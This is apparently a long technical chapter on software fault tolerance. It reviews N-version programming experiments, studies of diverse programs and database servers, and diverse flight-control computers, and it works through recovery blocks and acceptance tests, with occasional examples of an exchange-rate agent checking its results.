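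Another shared fault was in the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. One method measures the angle at one of the points between the lines to the other two. If the points are in line, this angle is 0 degrees when the chosen point is at one end and 180 degrees when it is in the middle. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson attributed this fault to a weak grasp of geometry and the cosine fault to a weak grasp of numerical analysis. They did not blame the specification for either fault.

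How often a shared fault leads to a shared failure depends on the rest of each program. The cosine fault made two or more versions fail on the same input only eight times. The straight-line fault made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

Different faults can also make programs fail on the same inputs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found cases in which apparently unrelated logical errors produced correlated failures. They attributed this to special-case inputs that are hard to handle in several parts of the solution, so that one programmer makes a mistake in one part and another programmer in a different part. They doubted that minor changes to the development environment would help much. A later NASA paper by Prokop quotes them as including a change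 of programming language among the measures with little effect.

The problem the programmers were given may itself have made joint failures more common through error masking, a mechanism described in *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995). Suppose that an output is true if either of two conditions holds, and that two versions sometimes get the second condition wrong, independently of each other, with probabilities *a* and *b*. When the first condition holds, the output is true anyway, which hides the error. Let *m* be the probability that the first condition does not hold. Each version then fails visibly with probability *ma* or *mb*. If these visible failures were independent, both versions would fail together with probability *m*²*ab*. The true probability is *mab*, which is larger by a factor of 1/*m*. If errors can show on only one input in 20, the two versions fail together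 20 times as often as they would if their visible failures were independent, even though their internal errors are independent.

The launch interceptor specification contains many such "or" operations. Bishop's analysis suggests they could raise coincident failures by a factor of ten to a hundred, which would make the problem close to a worst case. Still, masking occurs to some extent in any program that reduces many intermediate values to a few outputs.

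Knight and Leveson's specification was unusually clean, but in other experiments the specification was a major source of the faults that remained in finished programs. Bishop describes a German study of reactor-protection software in which specification faults made up 12 of 104 faults overall but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. In the Project on Diverse Software, teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote three versions of a similar program. All seven faults found when the researchers compared the finished versions came from omissions or ambiguities in the requirements. Five appeared in only one version, because the teams had read the same unclear passage differently, and two appeared in two versions.

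Follow-up work on the same programs found some strongly negative correlations between failures, the favourable case that Littlewood and Miller had shown to be possible. One program's fault always produced a wrong 1 and its counterpart's fault always produced a wrong 0, so at least one of them was right on any input.

### The dispute with UCLA

Avižienis, who had helped invent N-version programming at UCLA, rejected the experiment as a test of his method. So did three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued in several papers that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson quoted their objections and answered them in turn in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

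One complaint was about the programmers and their methods. Avižienis wrote of "classroom programmers" and a casual process, and Joseph doubted the quality of the programs because no development standard was required. Knight and Leveson answered that not imposing a single method did not mean the students had used none, and that the programs were measurably good. The programs' average failure rate was 0.0007, compared with 0.27 for the 18 versions in an earlier UCLA experiment by Kelly, where a vote among three still failed on 20 percent of inputs. Knight and Leveson conceded that this comparison may be unfair, because Kelly might have chosen his 100 inputs to be difficult.

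All the experiments on both sides used students. UCLA paid its students and had them work in pairs over a summer, but Knight and Leveson saw no reason why this would make them less likely to make the same mistakes. They suspected that professionals might even make less varied errors than students. The faults of one Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience caused failures that correlated with those of a Virginia student who had none, though a single case is weak evidence.

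Joseph also objected that 200 acceptance cases were far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their programs before submitting them, and that the 200 cases were only meant to ensure each version was fit for the experiment. More testing would certainly have removed some faults, but it is less clear whether it would have removed the shared ones. Knight and Leveson cite a study by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson, with eight versions of another program, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. Test designers may well overlook the same special cases as the programmers.

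Joseph disputed Knight and Leveson's definition of failure, which counted a voting system as failed whenever most of its versions failed. Joseph argued that the system produces a wrong result only if those versions make similar errors, since otherwise the voter finds no majority. Knight and Leveson replied that a system also fails when it gives no answer but should, and that under Joseph's definition one could make any program perfectly reliable by having it abort every time.

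That argument is convincing for a flight computer, but less so for an agent that can stop and ask. Joseph's distinction made no difference to the count in this experiment. A student in Knight's department repeated the vote separately for each of the 241 bits, as the critics had suggested, and got identical results. Voting bit by bit would have produced the right answer for any triple whose two failed versions had no wrong bits in common, so versions that failed together must generally have had some of the same bits wrong.

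The critics' best evidence was their own UCLA six-language study. Six two-person teams wrote an aircraft's automatic-landing program from one specification, each in a different programming language. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, of which only one pair was identical. The 11 faults found afterwards included another identical pair. Bishop attributes both pairs to procedural slips, namely illegible text and a team's failure to act on a specification change. Avižienis and Lyu presented the result as a major disagreement with Knight and Leveson.

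The UCLA researchers counted faults but did not test whether failures were independent. They ran the programs on 1,000 simulated inputs but published no failure rates. A count of identical faults misses cases in which different faults cause failures on the same input, and it does not show how many failures each fault causes.

Knight and Leveson also doubted that the six programs were very diverse. The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages, compared with six for the launch interceptor, and prescribed algorithms exactly. The cross-check points fixed which intermediate values each version had to compute and in what order. All versions also had to keep the same internal variables so that the system could restore a failed version with data from the others. The UCLA team concluded that it had overspecified part of the logic. Any N-version system that votes on intermediate results faces this conflict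 between comparison and diversity, because the versions are no longer free to compute the compared values in their own way.

Lyu and a colleague, Y. He, used an improved form of the UCLA process for another flight-control experiment. Bishop reports that after the first of two acceptance tests, an average triple of versions was 13 times as reliable as a single version. After the second test, 11 of the 12 versions had no known faults left. Versions that seldom fail also seldom fail together, but that alone does not make their remaining failures independent.

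Knight and Leveson had claimed less than their critics attributed to them. They wrote that their result depended on the program they had studied and did not show that N-version programming does not work. They objected to calculations that assume versions fail independently. Regulators interpreted the safety level required for critical aircraft systems as at most one failure in a billion hours of operation, and Knight and Leveson knew of no evidence that N-version programming could guarantee it.

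### The NASA four-university experiment

In 1985, NASA's Langley Research Center sponsored a larger experiment on the same question, with a more demanding program and a more elaborate process. Kelly, one of the critics, was among its leaders. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) published the results in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Graduate students at four universities formed 20 two-person teams, and each team spent ten weeks writing a Pascal program to estimate a vehicle's acceleration. The program had to read eight accelerometers mounted in pairs on the four sloping faces of a pyramid-shaped housing, detect when a sensor had failed, and calculate the acceleration from the rest. Each version had to pass 75 acceptance cases and 1,196 certification cases before running on about 920,000 further inputs.

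According to Knight and Leveson's reply, the group concluded, as they had, that failures were not independent. This program has little room for error masking, so the earlier result was not just a by-product of "or" operations in the launch interceptor problem.

How much voting helped depended heavily on the situation. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, computed the average failure rates separately for six operating states, according to how many sensors had failed beforehand and whether another failed during the test:

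| Sensors already failed | Another fails during the test | One version, failures per million | Three voting, failures per million | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 73 | 17 | 4.3 times |
| 0 | yes | 472 | 140 | 3.4 times |
| 1 | no | 38 | 18 | 2.1 times |
| 1 | yes | 6,387 | 100 | 64 times |
| 2 | no | 83 | 17 | 4.9 times |
| 2 | yes | 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 times |

Bishop gives a factor of four as the overall average reduction in failures, but triples varied widely. In any given operating state, 60 to 80 percent of them masked every failure, while a tenth of all triples reduced failures by 20 percent or less. A buyer of one three-version system would probably have got a very good one, with some risk of paying for three versions and getting almost no benefit.

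Walker and Caglayan (1991), in *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, investigated why the programs failed together. They distinguished a programmer's misconception from the faulty code it leads to, and examined eight misconceptions across ten versions. To find a broken sensor, the program compares the readings from each pair of faces, which gives six comparisons. Five teams at three universities mishandled the case where exactly four comparisons are out of tolerance. Several had assumed it could not happen. As a result, two of these versions failed on exactly the same inputs.

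Shared misconceptions accounted for the correlation between 14 pairs of versions. Walker and Caglayan listed 17 more pairs in which unrelated misconceptions led to related failures. For instance, one team had used the wrong coordinate system, while another had miscalculated a threshold. Both errors matter most when the sensors are badly out of alignment or the permitted tolerance is very small, so the two programs tended to fail under the same conditions. Brilliant and colleagues had observed the same pattern in a different application, the launch interceptor programs.

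Conversely, two teams made the same mistake, but it never made both versions fail on the same input. Both teams forgot to set the best estimate of acceleration to "undefined" when too few sensors remained for any estimate. This caused 2,197 failures in one version and 41,528 in the other. The failures didn't coincide because the two programs reached the faulty code under different circumstances.

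Using four universities mostly did not produce the intended diversity. Related misconceptions occurred across sites significantly more often than chance would explain, with North Carolina State University the only exception. Walker and Caglayan concluded that using different sites is unlikely to reduce coincident failures.

### A repeat in Hong Kong

In 2002 the Chinese University of Hong Kong had 34 teams of four undergraduates each write a C program for the same accelerometer problem, from a specification that by then had few errors left. In tests on 100,000 random inputs, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005), 30 of the 34 versions never failed. The other four failed 4,731 times in total. Two versions failed together on 57 inputs, and three or more never failed on the same input.

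During development, the teams made some of the same mistakes as the NASA teams had 17 years earlier, though acceptance testing later eliminated these mistakes. Four teams forgot to cut the sensor readings down to 12 bits, as 11 of the 20 NASA teams had. Thirteen teams set the display module's mode wrongly, even though that module was the easiest part. Cai and colleagues suspect that programmers paid it too little attention because it was easy. Difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's sense can evidently be high even for trivial work.

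The 57 coincident failures look very different from those of Knight and Leveson. With the published failure counts, independence predicts about 63, slightly more than the number observed. The three pairs that matter show why this overall agreement means little:

| Versions | Failed together | Expected if independent | Expected if independent within each operating state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 and 34 | 25 | 8.3 | 23.5 |
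| 29 and 34 | 32 | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| 22 and 29 | 0 | 17.1 | 2.1 |

Versions 22 and 34 failed together three times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. Both failed mainly when a sensor failed during the test, and the excess almost disappears when the calculation treats each operating state separately. Version 29 failed only in exceptional states, where version 22 rarely failed. One pair's positive correlation happened to cancel out another's negative correlation. Only four programs were imperfect, so a different sample of students could easily have produced a net positive or negative correlation.

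Cai and colleagues concluded that three versions were 900 to 20,000 times as reliable as one, but they made a counting error. They divided the 57 coincident failures by the 5,984 possible triples, as if each failure affected only one triple. When versions 22 and 34 fail on the same input, all 32 triples containing both fail. Corrected for this, the average triple fails about 0.3 times in 100,000 inputs, against 139 for the average single version. That is still an improvement of roughly 460 times, far above anything in the earlier experiments. None of the 57 coincident failures would have occurred without version 34, whose programmers had written some expected test results directly into the code.

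Cai and colleagues' comparison with NASA needs a similar correction. They put the average failure rate of the NASA versions at 0.069, about 50 times their own. Knight and Leveson's reply gives 0.006, which is also the average of the six operating states in the earlier table, so the Hong Kong programs were probably about four times as reliable. Cai and colleagues attribute the difference to the stable specification, better teaching and a more orderly process.

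### Three average versions or one good one

Les Hatton, a software engineer, argued in *N-version design versus one good version* (1997) that a project with enough money for three versions would do better to build three ordinary programs and have them vote than to spend the money on one excellent program. He accepted that versions do not fail independently, but thought the gain from voting was still larger than the gap between ordinary software and the best that the industry could produce. He expected the advantage to grow as software improved.

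Littlewood and colleagues challenged that last expectation. They used the launch interceptor data to imitate a better development process, by removing the worst versions one at a time and recalculating the benefit of voting among the rest:

| Worst versions removed | One version, failures per million | Three voting, failures per million | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 698 | 36.7 | 19 times |
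| 1 | 354 | 31.7 | 11 times |
| 4 | 191 | 25.8 | 7 times |
| 9 | 70 | 1.5 | 47 times |
| 15 | 17 | 0.2 | 92 times |

The benefit of voting dips at first, because version 22 and other bad programs that were easy to outvote are lost, and then rises broadly as Hatton expected. In the NASA data, the benefit tends to fall as single versions become more reliable. Voting helped least, by a factor of two, in the state where single versions were most reliable, and most in the two states where they were least reliable. Littlewood and colleagues admitted that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. In their preliminary modeling, the dependence between versions could grow or shrink as reliability improves, and they saw no way to predict which would happen on a given project.

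Lui Sha reached the opposite conclusion from Hatton in 2001. According to *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), Sha assumed a fixed budget of time and money and found that one carefully built version almost always beats three that share that budget. In the launch interceptor data, such a version would need to fail on fewer than 37 inputs in a million to beat the average triple. Eight of the 27 students managed that on their own, but nobody could have identified them beforehand because all 27 programs had passed their 200 acceptance cases.

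## Evidence from large program collections and systems in service

The largest experiment with human programmers compared 34 programs, and each experiment used a single problem. These samples are too small to show how the benefit of a second version varies between problems, or how it changes as programs get better. Programming contests provide many more programs and problems. Evidence from commercial products and aircraft is closer to practice but harder to interpret.

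### Thousands of programs for the same problem

The UVa Online Judge is a website where anyone can submit programs that solve set problems. Miguel Revilla of the University of Valladolid started it, and by May 2004 it had collected about 2.5 million programs for some 1,500 problems, mostly from people of student age worldwide. In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (2008), van der Meulen and Revilla studied 36,123 programs for one problem in detail, then repeated the main calculations for sixty problems and 89,402 programs. Van der Meulen's doctoral thesis, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2008), gives the fullest account.

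The problem they studied in detail involves sequences that start at any positive whole number and stop at 1. Each even number is followed by half its value, and each odd number by three times its value plus one. Given two numbers *i* and *j*, the program must find the longest such sequence that starts between them. Van der Meulen ran the programs on all 2,500 pairs of numbers from 1 to 50. Of 13,575 authors, 5,518 got every pair right with their first submission.

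The most common mistake was to assume that *i* would never be larger than *j*, which the specification does not guarantee. When *i* is larger, a loop that counts up from *i* to *j* never runs, so the program fails on 49 percent of the pairs. For these pairs, 3,114 first submissions gave the answer 0, 541 gave 1, and 145 gave −1. Two programs with the same mistake can therefore give different answers, and comparing their outputs would reveal the error.

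Van der Meulen and Revilla formed pairs using only each author's first submission, because later ones tend to repeat the same faults. They estimated Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty function directly from the share of programs that failed on each input, and used it to calculate the probability that two randomly chosen programs would both fail. The gain from a second version is a single program's failure probability divided by this joint probability. They then removed the worst programs step by step, to imitate better testing, and recalculated the gain each time.

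The average gains over the sixty problems were as follows. The manuscript misstates the range in the first row, but the order of the figures shows the intended range.

| Failure probability of one program | Average gain from a second | Gain if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 19 times | 10 to 100 times |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 68 times | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 0.0001 to 0.001 | 135 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

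Poor programs failed almost independently. For good programs, the reliability gain from using two instead of one levelled off at a factor of about 100, because when one failed, the other also failed about 1% of the time. If their failures had been independent, that rate would have kept falling as the programs improved.

The gain from adding a second version need not shrink as failures become rarer. Suppose that a share *f* of all programs contain the same fault, that the rest are correct, and that the fault shows on a share *s* of inputs. One randomly chosen program fails with probability *fs* and two fail together with probability *f*²*s*. The gain is the ratio of these probabilities, 1/*f*, which does not depend on *s*. If one programmer in a hundred makes the mistake, a second version helps by a factor of 100, whether the fault shows on one input in ten or one in a million.

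Gains varied widely between problems, especially for the most reliable programs, and sometimes disappeared. One problem asks for the last non-zero digit of a factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to a given number. The most reliable of the incorrect programs all failed on the input 9375. Even the Online Judge accepted both 3 and 8 as answers for that input, and van der Meulen had to write a program to find out which was right. A factorial contains more factors of 2 than of 5 for any input of 2 or more, so its last non-zero digit is always even. A check for an odd digit would therefore have rejected the answer 3, whereas a second program from that group would have given the same wrong answer.

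### What another programming language adds

Requiring different languages is a common way to force diversity. *The Effectiveness of Choice of Programming Language as a Diversity Seeking Decision* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2005), an earlier study of three problems, found that pairs combining Pascal with C or C++ did as well as other pairs or better. The larger study compared language pairings with random groups of the same sizes, because splitting programs into groups can create differences by itself. Pairing C with Pascal increased the gain by 13 percent, C++ with Pascal by 7 percent, and C with C++ by 2 percent. These increases are small next to the factor of about a hundred from having a second program at all.

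The faults in the number-sequence problem suggest that the reason may be that changing the language prevents some slips in notation but not misreadings of the task. In Pascal a programmer writes a loop as `for i := m to n`, while C requires `for (i = m; i <= n; i++)`, where it is easy to type `<` for `<=` and miss the last number. One form of this fault appeared in 70 first submissions, 33 of them in C, 37 in C++ and none in Pascal. But the most common form of the mistake about *i* and *j*, which comes from misreading the task, appeared in 22 percent of the programs in C, 24 percent of those in C++ and 22 percent of those in Pascal.

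These programs are tens to hundreds of lines long, about the size of one routine in a commercial product, and their writers worked unsupervised. Some people submitted the same correct program under two names, though van der Meulen found little copying of incorrect ones. Improving the pool by removing programs is also artificial, since no developer knows which ones to remove. In the 2005 study, this left so few Pascal programs for one problem that the calculated gain approached infinity. The levelling-off is more trustworthy than any single figure because it appears in the average over many problems.

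### Bugs in four database products

An agent's developer will usually choose among existing tools rather than commission two new programs. Database servers are a useful test case because competing products accept roughly the same query language, SQL. Gashi, Popov and Strigini (2004), in *Fault Diversity among Off-The-Shelf SQL Database Servers*, collected 181 bug reports for Interbase, PostgreSQL, Oracle and Microsoft SQL Server. They translated the commands that trigger each bug into the other products' dialects where possible, and ran them on every product that could execute them.

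In 152 cases the product named in the report did fail. Adding up the published counts for the four products gives this picture:

| What happened | Number of bugs |
|---|---|
| Wrong result, no error message | 67 |
| Wrong result, with an error message | 31 |
| Crash | 26 |
| Unacceptably slow | 10 |
| Other failure, no warning | 13 |
| Other failure, with a warning | 5 |

More than half of the bugs gave the user no warning, and most of those produced wrong-but-valid outputs. Ordinary database backup schemes assume that a failing server crashes or reports an error. Some make each change on one server and copy it to the others, so a wrong change reaches every server.

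The products seldom failed together. For 105 of the bugs, the commands ran on at least two products, and 89 of these bugs made at least one product fail. Twelve made two products fail, and none made three fail. Both products returned the same wrong result for only four of the twelve. Comparing outputs would therefore have revealed a problem for 85 of the 89 bugs, and the share was at least 94 percent for every pair of products.

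Interbase and Oracle never failed together on the 29 bugs that affected either of them, whereas PostgreSQL and SQL Server failed together on seven of 46. Oracle's good result rests on little evidence, however, because most Oracle reports omitted the commands that triggered the bug, and only 18 were usable.

The study counts each bug once, but a customer may trigger one bug every hour and another never, so the 4 percent figure can't be read as how often two database products are wrong together on queries that make one of them fail. A single shared bug in a popular function could cause more harm than all the unshared ones. Gashi and colleagues had no complete failure logs to settle this, and many vendors discourage reports of bugs they already know about. Users also can't report wrong answers they don't notice, so the table may undercount silent errors.

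A system that compares the outputs of two products can use only the features that both support. Seventy-six of the 181 bugs concerned features that only one product could run. The comparison must also allow for harmless differences, such as extra digits or padding with spaces.

*Fault Tolerance via Diversity for Off-The-Shelf Products* (Gashi, Popov and Strigini, 2007) followed up with later releases of two of the products and largely confirmed the first results. Again, no bug made more than two products fail. Running an old and a new release of the same product side by side would also have tolerated a significant fraction of the faults, without any need to translate between dialects.

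Gashi and colleagues also suggest an option that needs only one product, which is to put the same question to it in a different form. SQL often allows several logically equivalent ways to request the same data, and a set of rephrasing rules would have tolerated at least 60 percent of the bugs they studied. Similarly, an agent with only one exchange-rate service could ask for all the rates in the week around 1 January, and the reply may show that there is no rate for that day.

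Comparing programs can cast doubt on all of them. In 1994 Les Hatton and Andy Roberts reported on nine commercial packages for processing seismic data, all written in Fortran and run on the same data with the same settings. Each package gave a precise-looking answer, but the results differed in the first or second decimal place, which in van der Meulen's view made them essentially useless. Hatton and Roberts traced the differences entirely to software errors.

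### Aircraft with diverse computers

Airbus used dual programs on the A310 and went further with the A320, which entered service in 1988 as the first civil aircraft with digital electrical flight controls. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes the A320's design. The aircraft has two types of flight control computer, made by different manufacturers and built around different processors. Each computer has a control channel and a monitoring channel, and the software differs between channels and between types, making four different pieces of software.

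The computer continuously compares the outputs of its two channels. If they differ by more than a set threshold for longer than a set time, the system isolates that computer and another takes over. The threshold and the delay prevent small or brief differences from disabling a healthy computer. One working computer is enough to fly the aircraft, and the rudder and horizontal stabiliser have a mechanical backup. Airbus treated the diversity as an extra precaution and still developed all the software to the strictest standard then in force.

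While developing an earlier aircraft, the 7J7, Boeing found that its separate teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they were no longer independent. It decided against diverse application software for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have made errors in the requirements harder to find. This is a serious argument, since many of the shared faults in the experiments came from specifications.

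The 777 has three identical primary flight computers, each with three different processors, from Intel, Motorola and AMD, which need different compilers. Ashmore and colleagues say that different teams wrote the software for the three processors, which is hard to reconcile with Boeing's decision. But they agree that most of the diversity comes from the hardware and compilers. This diversity protects against a faulty chip or compiler, but much less against a mistaken formula in the requirements.

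Both designs avoid the weakness of Ariane 5's identical backup. Ashmore and colleagues describe a similar failure at NATS, which runs air traffic control in Britain. A latent fault made the primary flight server shut down, and the secondary server, which ran identical software, then shut down too. The outage affected up to 1,900 flights and 230,000 passengers.

### Why a good record proves little

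By December 1992 the A320 had flown 1.5 million hours. Even if its flight control software never failed catastrophically in that time, the record could not rule out a failure rate about 2,000 times the limit of one per billion hours that regulators apply to catastrophic failures. If such failures occur at a constant rate *λ* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*), which stays above 5 percent as long as *λ* is below about 3/*T*. For the A320, that is two failures per million hours. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is within the limit would take about three billion hours without a failure.

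A long service record can mislead. In June 2020, all three primary flight control computers on an Airbus A330 failed almost at once as it touched down in Taipei. The ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes became unavailable, and the crew, braking manually, stopped the aircraft about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles, and no other failure of this kind is on record.

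Some software in service has proved very reliable. Littlewood and colleagues cite Shooman's tentative analysis of US aviation records, which covered avionics software whose failures were serious enough to prompt official safety directives. The estimated failure rates ranged from one per million hours to one per hundred million hours. But Littlewood and colleagues stress that measuring reliability after years of use is different from knowing it before the first flight, when someone has to approve the design.

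Even a sufficiently long record would not show how much diversity had contributed, because the A320 also had careful development, spare computers and a mechanical backup. Ashmore and colleagues report that both computers of one type were lost once in those 1.5 million hours, after the air conditioning failed and a batch of parts could not withstand the heat. The other type took over, which supports diverse hardware but provides no evidence about software faults. Equally good records for Airbus and Boeing aircraft would not show which approach to software is better either.

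Accident records can also be biased against diversity because they can miss its successes. When a comparison catches a software fault and a spare computer takes over, the public may never hear of it.

### Stopping safely and choosing an answer

Railway signalling was among the first uses of diverse software, and Bishop lists it alongside aircraft and reactor protection. If a signalling system runs two diverse programs and they disagree, it turns the lights red. This stops the trains, so nobody needs to know immediately which program was right.

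According to a passage van der Meulen quotes from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, a system with a safe state can require all versions to agree and move to that state if they don't. For a system that has no safe state and must keep running, the standard suggests majority voting and, if there is no majority, taking the middle value or freezing the output until the versions agree again. The 777 uses the middle value, so one wildly wrong number cannot determine the result, but two numbers that are wrong in the same direction can.

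The safety advantage of stopping over voting does not depend on independent failures. On an input of any difficulty *θ*, the chance that two programs both fail, *θ*², never exceeds the majority vote's 3*θ*² − 2*θ*³, so the advantage survives however strongly failures cluster on the hard inputs. Knight and Leveson's published counts make it possible to put numbers on the difference:

| System | Wrong answers per million inputs | Stops per million inputs |
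|---|---|---|
| One version | 702 | none |
| Two versions, stop on disagreement | at most 13 | about 1,380 |
| Three versions, majority vote | 37 | very few |

The figure of 13 assumes that two versions that fail together always give the same wrong output. Whenever their outputs differ, the pair stops instead of returning a wrong output.

Whether the extra stops are acceptable depends on what happens when the system stops. Shutting down Ariane 5's two units would have been reasonable on the ground, but in flight it left the rocket without guidance. The A320's designers avoided this problem by stopping only the computer whose channels disagree, but this works only if another working computer remains. At NATS, the servers shut down as designed, which caused widespread disruption.

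An agent with two conflicting exchange rates can usually hold the invoice and ask someone, much as a signalling system can hold a train. But if the conflict appears after the agent has debited one account and before it has credited the other, stopping leaves the books wrong. The agent must therefore either compare the rates before it moves any money or be able to reverse the debit.

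## Acceptance tests and recovery blocks

A *recovery block* is a program structure that can reverse a step. Brian Randell's research group at the University of Newcastle upon Tyne introduced it in 1974, and Randell published his own paper on it in 1975. Randell's *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (1978 reprint) describes the aim as coping with errors caused by mistakes left in a design, as well as by failing hardware. Unlike N-version programming, a recovery block normally runs only one method and uses an acceptance test to judge the result.

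### Save, run, test, restore

Melliar-Smith (1983), in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, a report for NASA, illustrates the structure with a program that puts a list of numbers in order. It has three sorting methods, called quickersort, quicksort and bubble sort, and works as follows:

1. The system marks a recovery point, so that it can later return to the present state.
2. It runs the primary method, quickersort.
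3. It runs the acceptance test on the sorted list. If the method crashes or exceeds a time limit, that counts as a failure too.
4. If the list passes, the system discards the recovery point and the program carries on.
5. If the list fails, the system restores the original list, runs quicksort and applies the same test. If that fails as well, it restores the list again and tries bubble sort.
6. If no method passes, the block reports an error. When the block sits inside a larger recovery block, the larger one goes back to its own recovery point and tries its own alternate.

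Restoring the state undoes everything a failed method did, so nobody has to work out what it damaged. The system saves the old value of a variable just before a method first changes it, because copying the whole state at every recovery point would be far too slow.

The alternates need not be equally good. Simcox's *Software Fault Tolerance* (1988), a study for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, suggests a radar tracker whose primary method is an elaborate statistical filter. Its first alternate is a simpler filter, and its last merely projects the aircraft's previous course forward. An earlier release of the same program can also serve as the alternate. Melliar-Smith credits NASA staff with suggesting that a simple, thoroughly checked flight-control program could stay in place as a backup for each improved version.

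A recovery block can't undo some actions, such as emailing an invoice for $11,234. The simplest remedy is to keep these actions outside the block. The agent fetches the rate and calculates the amount inside the block, then sends the invoice only after the amount passes the acceptance test.

The same rule applies to other programs that might use the result. If one process passes an untested value to a second, and the second passes something on to a third, rolling back the first means rolling back all three. Engineers call this the domino effect, and in the worst case the whole system returns to its starting point. Simcox considered that unacceptable in a real-time system. The usual solution is to group processes that communicate only with each other and have the whole group enter and leave the recovery block together.

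Once an action has reached the outside world, the only remaining option is to compensate for it, for example by cancelling an invoice and issuing a credit note. Simcox notes that such measures depend heavily on the application and can be hard to design. They must also be planned in advance, and the customer may have paid before the invoice is cancelled.

### What a test can check

Hecht (1979), in *Fault-Tolerant Software*, called the acceptance test a critical feature of the recovery block and described techniques for constructing acceptance tests. Engineers commonly distinguish four kinds. A test of requirements checks the result against what the task requires. An accounting test checks that totals still agree. A reasonableness test checks that a value is within plausible limits or has not changed implausibly fast. A run-time check catches events such as division by zero.

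Sorting shows how much the choice matters. The obvious test is whether each number is at least as large as the one before it. A program that loses half the list can pass that test, and so can one that returns an empty list. Melliar-Smith's example therefore adds an accounting test, that the numbers must have the same sum as before. A complete test would check that every number occurs as often in the output as in the input. For the input 3, 1, 2 the three tests give these verdicts:

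| Output | In order | In order, same sum | In order, same numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | accept | accept | accept |
| 1, 2 | accept | reject | reject |
| 2, 2, 2 | accept | accept | reject |
| 3, 1, 2 | reject | reject | reject |

Checking the sum is a compromise to save computing time. How well it works depends on which mistakes the sorting program makes. It will almost always catch a program that drops numbers, but never one that adds 1 to an item and subtracts 1 from its neighbor. Detection coverage, the share of wrong results that a test catches, therefore depends on both the test and the program, and a figure measured on one program may not hold for its replacement.

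For the exchange-rate agent, checking that the rate is between 0.8 and 1.6 dollars to the euro is a reasonableness test, and the December rate always passes it. A test of requirements compares the rate's date with the date the contract calls for, so it always rejects the December rate.

Early writers on recovery blocks accepted tests that were weaker than a full check of correctness, partly to save computing time. Some suggested that a test should take a tenth as long as the calculation it checks. Melliar-Smith thought this optimistic and expected the two to take about the same time. In some cases the test seems to take much longer. For example, a heap is a data structure that keeps numbers partly in order. Adding a number to a heap of a million items involves about 20 of them, but checking afterwards that the heap is still in order means visiting all million.

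Melliar-Smith's solution was to test each operation rigorously. The test confirms that the few items that should have changed now have the right values, and that no other item has changed. If the heap was in order beforehand and every insertion passes, it stays in order. The second check is easy to forget. An agent that updates one customer's address should check that the new address is right and that it hasn't altered anyone else's.

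A loose test has an advantage over voting because it can accept more than one right answer. Simcox describes an experiment with 16 student programs for managing parcel deliveries. The researchers estimated each program's reliability from 50 test inputs, formed 50 random groups of three, and used another 50 inputs to compare the groups' predicted and observed reliability. The models that allowed for dependent failures predicted the reliability of recovery blocks well. No model worked for majority voting, because two programs could return different delivery plans that were both correct, and the voter would count them as a disagreement.

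### How many wrong results get through

Let *p* be the probability that the primary method's result is wrong, and *c* the test's coverage. The test also rejects a share *f* of right results, which are false alarms. The alternate is wrong with probability *r* when the primary was wrong and with probability *s* when the primary was right. A wrong result can then leave the block by three routes:

- The primary is wrong and the test misses it, with probability *p*(1 − *c*).
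- The test catches the primary's mistake, but the alternate is wrong as well and the test misses that, with probability *pc* × *r*(1 − *c*).
- The primary is right but the test rejects it, and the alternate is wrong and passes, with probability (1 − *p*)*f* × *s*(1 − *c*).

Adding these up gives

P(wrong result accepted) = (1 − *c*)[*p* + *pcr* + (1 − *p*)*fs*].

Suppose the primary is wrong 5 percent of the time, and the acceptance test rejects 70 percent of wrong results and 2 percent of right ones. Suppose also that the alternate is wrong 30 percent of the time when the primary is wrong and 5 percent of the time otherwise.

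| Outcome | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Right result accepted | 97.27% |
| Primary's wrong result accepted | 1.50% |
| Alternate's wrong result accepted after a justified rejection | 0.32% |
| Alternate's wrong result accepted after a false alarm | 0.03% |
| Both results rejected, error reported | 0.89% |

Wrong results fall from 5 percent to about 1.8 percent. Of that, 1.5 points are mistakes that the first test missed, so the alternate never ran. Even a perfect alternate would therefore leave 1.5 percent. Raising coverage from 70 to 90 percent with the same mediocre alternate would leave 0.64 percent.

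The alternate mainly lets the agent answer more requests. An agent that ran the same test but stopped on rejection would stop on 5.4 percent of requests, compared with 0.9 percent for the full recovery block. It would pass on 1.5 percent wrong results, slightly fewer than the full recovery block.

False alarms do little harm in this example because the alternate is usually right. They matter more when the test is poor. Simcox gives a model in which the test errs with the same probability *q* on right and wrong results. Even if both programs are flawless, the block fails with probability *q*², because the test may reject both. If the test is no better than chance (*q* = 0.5), the block fails a quarter of the time.

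The formula treats the second test as an independent chance to miss a mistake. But if the alternate returns exactly the wrong value that the test has just rejected, the test will reject it again, so a mistake common to both methods leads to an error report rather than a wrong result. In majority voting, by contrast, two versions that share a mistake outvote the third. A recovery block can't catch a mistake that the test shares with the primary.

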